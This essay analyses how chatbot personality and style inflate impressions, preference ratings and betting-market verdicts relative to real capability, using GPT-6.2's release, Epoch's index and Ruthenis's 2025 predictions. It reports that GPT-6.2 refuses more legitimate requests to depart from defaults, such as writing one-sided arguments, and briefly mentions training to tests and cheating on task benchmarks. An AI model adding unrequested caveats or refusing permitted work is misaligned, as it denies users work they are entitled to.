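On 7 October, OpenAI replaced the model again, introducing GPT-6 in ChatGPT's Chat tab along with Intelligent UI, which lets replies include diagrams, calculators and other interactive elements. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* add that GPT-6 can begin its answer while still thinking or searching. Someone splitting a restaurant bill might find a calculator far more useful than a paragraph of arithmetic, whether or not the new model was any better at arithmetic. Most paying customers got GPT-6 Sol, while people on the Free and Go plans got GPT-6 Luna, so their impressions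 of "GPT-6" were of different models.

### GPT-6.2 in the Chat tab

On 23 November 2026, OpenAI began offering paying customers GPT-6.2 in the Chat tab. This was a version of GPT-6.2 Sol, released six days earlier for other uses, that the company had tuned for everyday conversation. These are the percentages OpenAI reported from its own tests, as given by Clubic, a French technology site, and Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026):

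| Test | GPT-6 | GPT-6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Following complex instructions on difficult requests | 62.5 | 78.1 |
| Following legitimate requests to depart from default behaviour | 60.6 | 48.6 |
| Understanding images | 47.4 | 71.7 |
| Finding obscure information on the web, at the highest reasoning level tested | 54.4 | 64.5 |
| Specialist tasks, at the lowest reasoning level | 52 | 65 |
| Following the rules for under-18s in hard conversations about emotional dependence on AI | 77.1 | 94.3 |

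The first two rows both measure whether the chatbot does what a user asks. The failure rate fell from 37.5% to 21.9% on complex instructions but rose from 39.4% to 51.4% on requests to set aside a default. Clubic gives the example of asking for an argument for one side of a controversial question. GPT-6.2 is more inclined than GPT-6 to include the other side's arguments even when the task doesn't call for them.

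Training has probably given greater priority to OpenAI's default rules, rather than made GPT-6.2 worse at understanding such requests, since it can follow more complicated ones. On the best-elicitation view, it can probably still write a one-sided argument, and the right prompt might get one. A debating coach who wants practice speeches has still lost something on the ordinary-use view, because the older model wrote one-sided arguments more often.

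The value of this trade depends on how often a user asks the model to depart from its defaults. If the two rates applied to everyday requests, GPT-6.2 would satisfy fewer requests overall only for someone who did so more than about 57% of the time, and hardly anyone does. But OpenAI chose requests that were difficult for the models, so the rates for ordinary requests are probably higher and the changes may be smaller.

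The results for factual accuracy were mixed as well. Clubic reports that GPT-6.2 made far fewer false statements on requests where users had previously flagged factual errors. On other factual questions, and in medicine, law and finance, it made errors about as often as GPT-6 Sol. The improvement could be real but limited to the kinds of error that people report. If many of the flagged errors came from GPT-6, part of the improvement could also come from how OpenAI selected the test, as with MultiChallenge.

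The gains in image understanding and web research are harder to attribute to a pleasant manner, since a friendly tone doesn't help a chatbot read the small print on a label. GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* also reports that OpenAI rates the Chat version Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. A model tuned for everyday conversation can therefore still have very advanced abilities.

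OpenAI's announcement of the parent model, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also mixes ability and manner. It calls GPT-6.2 Sol smarter than GPT-6.1 Sol and says the new model writes naturally and is intuitive to work with. It reports a 5.3-point gain over GPT-6.1 Sol on OpenAI's internal test of long professional tasks. The parent model had therefore changed in both respects before OpenAI tuned it for chat.

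### Separating the model from its tuning

To find out how much of an improvement came from the new model and how much from its conversational tuning, an evaluator would need four versions of the chatbot. The scores in this example are invented:

| | Old tuning | New tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 66 |
| New model | 70 | 80 |

The new model adds 10 points by itself and the new tuning adds 6. The remaining 4 points appear only when the two are combined, perhaps because the new model can follow the tuning's instructions better. A release normally lets people compare only the old score of 60 with the new score of 80. They can't tell from those two scores whether the tuning contributed all 20 points, contributed none, or lowered a score that would otherwise have been higher.

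OpenAI could show what the last stage of GPT-6.2's tuning did by giving the parent model the same tests as the Chat version. That comparison still wouldn't isolate the effect of personality, because tuning for conversation can include training in reading photographs or handling several requirements at once. Isolating it would require a retraining experiment like Ibrahim and colleagues'.

Company figures also need outside checks. OpenAI chose the questions, the settings and the older model for comparison, and it has a product to sell. Its claims still count as evidence, and the fall from 60.6% to 48.6% is particularly believable because the company had no commercial reason to invent it. But in April 2025, OpenAI's own tests misled it because none of them measured what went wrong.

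Outside researchers have already found changes that OpenAI's description of another GPT-4o update didn't suggest. On 27 March 2025, the company announced a version that it said was better at coding, followed instructions more closely and wrote more clearly. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a version from the same month was more persuasive but less accurate than the one from August 2024.

An outside test also has to use the version of the model that people chat with. unwire.hk's *ChatGPT 對話分頁換上 GPT-6.2 Sol 付費先用 舊模型 12 月 23 日退役* (2026) notes that Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6.2 Sol a score of 57 on its index, against a median of 44 for comparable models. But Artificial Analysis tested the version sold to software developers, at the maximum reasoning setting. As with Llama 4 Maverick, this wasn't the version most people used. The score is independent evidence that the parent model is strong,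 but it doesn't show how the Chat version compares with GPT-6.

Journalists tried the Chat version. For TechRadar's *I tested ChatGPT’s GPT-6.2 to see if it could handle a change*, a reporter asked for five weekday dinners for two people on a budget of $65. Each had to take under 30 minutes and contain no dairy or seafood, and Monday's leftovers had to go into Wednesday's meal. The reporter then added that Wednesday's dinner had to be portable and eaten cold, but did not repeat the other conditions. GPT-6.2 changed Wednesday's dinner to cold wraps that still used Monday's leftover chicken, and kept the other dinners the same.

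This is a sensible test of coherence, with conditions that a reader can check, but it produced only one success, and the reporter didn't describe giving the same task to GPT-6. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-6 succeeds on 62.5% of difficult requests and GPT-6.2 on 78.1%, so a single success is only 1.25 times as likely from the new model. A tester would need to give each model about 130 difficult requests to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Neither a reporter nor a user deciding whether the new version feels smarter can run that many in an afternoon.

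A small group could run a blind comparison of GPT-6 and GPT-6.2. Mynavi News reports that GPT-6 remains in ChatGPT's model menu, so testers could give both models identical requests and hide the model names from whoever marks the answers. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just got a major GPT-6.2 upgrade* suggests a suitable request, which is to plan a Thanksgiving morning with dinner at 3 p.m. and a turkey that needs four hours in the oven and half an hour to rest. The turkey has to go in by 10:30 a.m., so any schedule with a later start is wrong, even if it is charmingly written.

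## What follows for forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters often assume that chatbots will improve about as much next year as they did last year. This works only if whatever caused the past gains can keep causing them. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 a stronger underlying model and also tuned it for conversation, and one kind of improvement may have much more room left than the other.

### Whether charm can keep improving

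A commenter under *A Bear Case* agreed that better personality was a real and important improvement but called it a one-off unhobbling. Training on human ratings turned text predictors into chatbots and made them hugely more useful. The next step, from the personality of OpenAI's chatbot to Claude's, was noticeable but much smaller. The commenter could imagine more training making a model 100 times better at mathematics, but could not say what a personality 100 times better would even mean.

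If this is right, better personality gives a one-time gain in usefulness. A forecaster who counts that gain as part of the trend will overestimate future progress.

Another commenter suspected that gains in personality look limited only because nobody measures them well. Mathematics has clear tests that show a model's progress from basic algebra to new theorems, but there are no such tests to distinguish a helpful but generic chatbot from one perfectly attuned to a particular user. A future model might anticipate a user's unstated needs and adapt to their mood far better than chatbots do now.

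The first commenter replied that most of the work of building such an adviser would go into giving it a great deal of information about the user's life, projects and relationships, and into making it more intelligent, including better able to model other people and find the root of a problem. Less of the work would be on personality, and even that might require a manner suited to each person, whereas companies now mostly train one character for everybody.

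The reply is persuasive, though the comparison with mathematics is less exact than it sounds. A model that scores 22% on a mathematics test can't score 100 times as much, so "a hundred times better" has to mean something else, such as making a hundredth as many errors. Improvements in personality can also be enormous multiples when measured in the right units, as with InstructGPT's compute-equivalent gain on preference ratings. The argument is stronger if it is based on where future gains would come from.

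In the likability test LikeBench, a running summary of the user's preferences helped only two of the five models. This is limited evidence that more context can help, but only if the model can use it. If this holds for real users, attunement to the user will improve as memory and reasoning do, and forecasters don't need a separate trend for it. The remaining gains, from tone and layout, are the most likely to run out.

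### Separating style from substance in a forecast

Suppose the best chatbot's preference rating rises by 100 points a year, 60 from better answers and 40 from a more attractive style. Suppose also that style can add only 50 more points, because after that voters would find every leading chatbot about equally pleasant.

| Points gained after | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight extrapolation | 100 | 200 | 300 |
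| Style and substance forecast separately | 100 | 170 | 230 |
| Substance alone | 60 | 120 | 180 |

In the second year, style adds its last 10 points, so the rating gains 70 instead of 100. The straight extrapolation is 30 points too high after two years and 70 after three.

A 30-point error is modest. A chatbot 200 points ahead of today's best would beat it in 76% of votes, and one 170 points ahead would beat it in 73%. But the 170 points are the forecast gain in rating. The forecast gain in answer quality is 120 points, shown in the last row, so reading the straight extrapolation of 200 points as a forecast of ability would overstate the gain by two-thirds.

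The first column also shows why the mistake is hard to catch. The rating rises exactly as the straight line predicts for 15 months, because the gains from style last that long, so nobody could tell from the rating alone that two-fifths of the growth was about to end.

A forecaster could roughly estimate the two parts by comparing how fast Arena's ratings rise with and without style control. The estimate would be rough because the adjustment misses some kinds of charm and discounts some useful explanation. If style contributed 20 points a year instead of 40, its gains would stay below the 50-point limit for two years, and the straight-line forecast of 200 would be correct. If it contributed 60, the forecast would fall to 130. The limit itself is even harder to estimate, because a company may invent a new style that voters love.

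### Which indicators polish can move

Impressions have a poor record as a basis for forecasts. A writer for the magazine The Argument, who reviewed people's predictions about AI in 2025, was struck by how badly "predictions-from-vibes" had done. Those vibes included a general liking or dislike of technology as well as impressions of particular chatbots. Most serious forecasters use numbers instead, but a pleasant manner can raise some of these numbers too:

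| Indicator | How a pleasant manner can raise it | What else can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference ratings | Directly, since voters reward it | Who votes and what they ask |
| Number of users | Directly, since people return to a chatbot they like | Free access, advertising, a place in popular software |
| Revenue | Partly, since some customers pay for a pleasant product | Prices, sales contracts, shortage of computing power |
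| Epoch's index | Slightly, through the few tests that use human or machine judges | Training aimed at the tests |
| Time horizons | Hardly at all, since most tasks have checkable results | Cheating, unusually tidy tasks, few long tasks |

Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, a widely cited annual survey of the field, used Arena's preference ratings to argue that the leading models were getting closer together. It expressed the gaps as percentages of the ratings, which is a mistake even if voters judge perfectly, because only the differences between ratings are meaningful. A chatbot rated 1400 is 5% ahead of one rated 1330 and would win 60% of the votes between them. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every rating, the lead would become 21%, but the share of votes would stay the same.

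Style makes the narrowing gap in ratings between the top two companies harder to interpret. If the second-best company copies the leader's layout and tone, its chatbot's rating catches up somewhat, as the ratings of Gudibande's imitation models did, but the chatbot may be no better at solving problems.

Revenue is a better indicator, because a company that pays for a coding tool can see whether the code works. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures, used revenue as an indicator. When the group later compared the scenario with events, revenue was ahead of the prediction. But the group had revised its estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research, which made progress on that measure look slower than it had expected. Someone who watched only revenue would have concluded that the scenario was running early.

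AI revenue can grow faster or slower than test scores would suggest. One participant in a forecasting survey found that they had been somewhat too optimistic about nearly every benchmark and much too pessimistic about revenue. The usual warning is the opposite, that test scores improve faster than real usefulness. Customers may have been paying for a more pleasant chatbot, but they may instead have valued abilities that the benchmarks missed, or the forecaster may have underestimated how quickly businesses would buy the technology.

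### What Epoch's index measures

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *Included benchmarks* lists 59 tests, with published scores for 264 models. None of the tests is an Arena rating because, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the calculation needs scores between 0 and 1, and ratings like Arena's have no upper limit. Epoch would therefore have had to leave them out even if charm had no effect on votes.

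Most of the 59 tests have answers that a program or an answer key can check, but a few depend on judgement. In GDPval, professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's. In a creative writing test, language models judge the writing. Polish could raise a model's scores on both, though they are a small part of the collection.

The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* resembles Arena's, with a test in place of the second chatbot:

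expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is the test's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. A computer program estimates all three together from the test results, without using release dates or company names. Epoch then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful, as on Arena.

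Epoch gives the example of two tests, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, that both have a difficulty of 145.4 but have different slopes. The last column applies the formula to a score of 173, the highest that Epoch had published by late 2026:

| Test | Slope | Expected score at 140 | At 150 | At 173 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 39% | 59% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 25% | 72% | over 99% |

Two forecasters who each followed one of these tests would describe the same progress very differently. From 140 to 150, scores rise 47 points on ARC-AGI and 20 on the other test. From 150 to 173, the other test rises more, because ARC-AGI has little room left. Combining the tests removes much of this effect.

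When a model has several scores on one test, for instance from different amounts of reasoning, Epoch's index uses the highest. The index is therefore closer to measuring what a model can do at its best than what it does in ordinary use, and someone who chats with the default version may see much weaker performance than the score suggests. Forecasters can also learn little about consistency from the index, since one good result counts the same whether or not the model could repeat it.

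Epoch acknowledges that companies can train their models to do well on particular tests, which would make some models look more capable than they are. Epoch runs some of the tests itself, which protects against companies publishing only their best results but not against this kind of training.

A single number can also hide large differences between models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some tests are trivial for people but hard for AI, which makes it awkward to place people and AI on one scale. It therefore rates each person or model on four abilities instead of one. Rapid progress in mathematics could mislead forecasters by raising the overall index while another ability that a job needs hardly improves.

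### Questions that require a machine to pass as human

Forecasters also predict specific events, and what counts then depends on how the question is worded. The forecasting site Metaculus asks when someone will announce the first "weakly general AI", meaning a single system that meets four conditions. The system must do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and on a test of working out what pronouns refer to. It must learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. It must also reliably pass a typed Turing test of the kind required for the silver Loebner Prize, which was offered in a chatbot contest that has since ended.

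The first three conditions have little to do with personality, but the fourth depends heavily on how well a system pretends to be human. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, a persona alone doubled GPT-4.5's success. Companies have little commercial reason to build chatbots that pretend to be human, and good reasons to have them admit that they are machines. The question could therefore stay open long after a system had the other abilities, only because nobody had given it a human persona and arranged a suitable contest. Anyone who reads the predicted date as a forecast of general intelligence has to allow for that delay.

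A 2002 bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor uses a stricter version of the condition. Kurzweil bet that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. Three judges must each interview the machine and three people for two hours apiece. To pass, the machine must convince at least two judges that it is human and place level with or above at least two of the people in the judges' rankings.

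The two hours allowed in Kurzweil's bet leave far more time for difficult questions than the five or fifteen minutes in Jones and Bergen's games, so spelling mistakes and slang should help a machine less. It would also have to keep its story consistent, which partly tests coherence. But with only three judges, luck matters a great deal. A machine with an even chance of fooling each judge independently would fool at least two half the time. Kurzweil could also lose the bet if a system were more capable than any of the human contestants but still recognizable as a machine.

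### Betting on the best model

On betting markets, traders buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so the price roughly reflects how likely they think the event is. Many of these contracts are about which AI model is "best", and Arena's ranking usually determines which ones pay out.

Some contracts have used the word "capability" for Arena scores. In November 2024, the American exchange Kalshi told its regulator that it would offer a contract on "the difference in capability" between OpenAI's and Google's best models. Kalshi's *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification* (2024) defines that difference as one company's highest Arena score minus the other's. Robinhood's *AI capability growth this year?* offered contracts that paid out if any model reached 1500, 1550 or 1600 on Arena before 2026. Its rules used scores with style control switched off. In the invented example above, such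 a contract would count all 170 points as growth in capability, including the 50 that came from style.

The largest markets use the same setting. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) explains that Kalshi and Polymarket will both settle their December 2026 contracts on Arena's text ranking with style control removed. Traders are therefore predicting the raw votes, and a company can help traders who bet on it win by releasing a chattier model. By DeFi Rate's figures, Polymarket's monthly contracts on the best model had a total trading volume of about $200 million from August 2025 to October 2026.

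The written terms of a prediction market don't always include the style control setting. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* terms specify the leaderboard but not whether to apply style control. They list four criteria for choosing a winner, in order: a rank that allows for the uncertainty in each score, the score itself, the number of votes and the earlier release date.

Other markets have style control on. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September?* shows one from 2025 that Google won, with a trading volume of about $302,000. Google also won Polymarket's main contract that month, which had nearly ten times the volume. The two settings would produce different winners only if the adjustment changed which company ranked first.

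August 2025 may have been such a case. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported after GPT-5's release that the model led every category on LMArena. But Google won Polymarket's contract for the end of that month. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* shows that the contract was settled with style control off. GPT-5 might have led only with style control on, or a Google model might have overtaken it as more votes came in. Telling which happened would require the rankings for both settings on the same day.

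Even with perfect votes, these contracts would be a poor measure of how far apart the models are. On 24 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,539 points and its Gemini 4 Neon was third with 1,523. That gap means Carbon would win about 52% of votes between the two, yet a Kalshi contract on Carbon would pay a dollar and one on Neon nothing. Under Polymarket's rules, if two companies remain tied on rank and exact score, the one that comes first in the alphabet wins.

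The result of a forecast can also depend on whether it names a model or a company. Google won Polymarket's October 2026 contract, but everyone who bought one of Kalshi's three listed models lost, because none of them finished first. The two exchanges also check the ranking two hours apart, so a change of leader in between could give them different winners.

The prices can still be good forecasts of what the contracts measure. Polymarket traders may well have been right to give Google a 97% chance of finishing November in first place. But a journalist or an investor would be wrong to quote that price as the chance that Google has the most capable AI. A contract on ability would need a different way of deciding the winner, such as new problems with checkable answers and a minimum margin of victory.

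### How Ruthenis's predictions have fared

About 20 months of results are now available to compare with the predictions Ruthenis made in *A Bear Case* in March 2025. Scores on tests with checkable answers are the fairest evidence, because he argued that impressions were unreliable.

His prediction about GPT-5 did fairly well at first. He expected it to improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. When GPT-5 came out that August, CSET said it felt like a small step and found only a modest improvement over GPT-4.5 and o3. Epoch gives GPT-5 a score of 150, just 3 points more than a model OpenAI had released two months earlier.

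But small steps can add up quickly when they are frequent. Three points in two months is a rate of 18 points a year. Epoch's highest score rose at about the same rate, from 150 to 173 in the roughly 15 months to late 2026. Someone who compared each release only with the one before it could have found every step disappointing and missed how fast the models were improving.

According to Epoch, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. If that relationship had held, a gain of 23 points would mean tasks about 24 times as long. METR's current tasks are too short to confirm a rise of that size.

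Ruthenis mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025, though he said it might take years. He didn't say what score would count. Epoch later found errors in 43% of the problems in the first three of the test's four tiers. It now adjusts the old scores by assuming that a perfect model would have got only the other 57% right. A bet on a score of 90% by the end of 2025 would have lost however good the models were.

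On the corrected version of Tier 4, the hardest tier, GPT-5 scores 22% and the best score is now 100%. Ruthenis wrote before Tier 4 existed, so these scores aren't an exact test of his prediction. They support his view that models would solve the problems, though they didn't solve Tier 4 until 2026. They also support the first commenter's belief that training could greatly improve models' mathematics, since a warmer tone can't make a wrong answer correct.

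These results are less relevant to his broader claim that training on checkable tasks won't generalise far beyond them, because he expected progress on mathematics problems with known answers. Epoch's index is broader, but most of its tests also have checkable answers, so a rise in the index isn't enough to show whether he is right.

Ruthenis had also predicted "meaningless benchmark jumps". Benchmarks can't easily refute that, because any jump fits the prediction. A test on paid work is more relevant. One commenter on his essay complained that researchers avoided tests on which current models would be hopeless, and suggested letting models find and complete jobs on freelance websites. The Remote Labor Index now covers part of this. Its best score is 21%, which is low enough for Ruthenis to argue that models have improved more at mathematics than at useful work, but too high for him to call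 them useless at such jobs.

Ruthenis's claim about long tasks has held up worst. He thought that models were still as terrible at staying on target as GPT-3.5 had been, and that larger sets of memorised templates only hid the problem for longer. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% time horizon of about three hours on METR's tasks. Ruthenis had already objected that these tasks are tidier than real work. That difference limits how far the result extends to ordinary jobs, but it can't explain such a large improvement on tasks of the same kind.

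Ruthenis wrote that if AI solved mathematics, he wouldn't know how to estimate the consequences, and his other predictions might fail. A perfect score on Tier 4 doesn't meet that condition, since mathematicians also have to decide which questions are worth asking and prove results nobody yet knows. Ruthenis himself expected models to beat FrontierMath but not to solve mathematics. Still, someone who shared his views in 2025 should now think AI is more likely to solve mathematics than they did then.

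His main forecast was that current methods would not lead to AI that matches people in every area, and that someone would probably find a different approach in the 2030s. Results from 2026 can't confirm or refute that. But he also expected rival views to lose most of their plausibility by the end of 2025, which looks like a mistake given what has happened in mathematics since.

None of these scores test his claim that a better personality can make a chatbot feel smarter. A model can gain 23 points on Epoch's index and still be popular mostly because of its personality. But he used the claim to answer people who said that models felt increasingly smart, as though personality were enough to explain the feeling. The scores weaken that answer, because over the same period models also became much better at problems where personality doesn't help. At least some of those people may have been noticing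 a real change.
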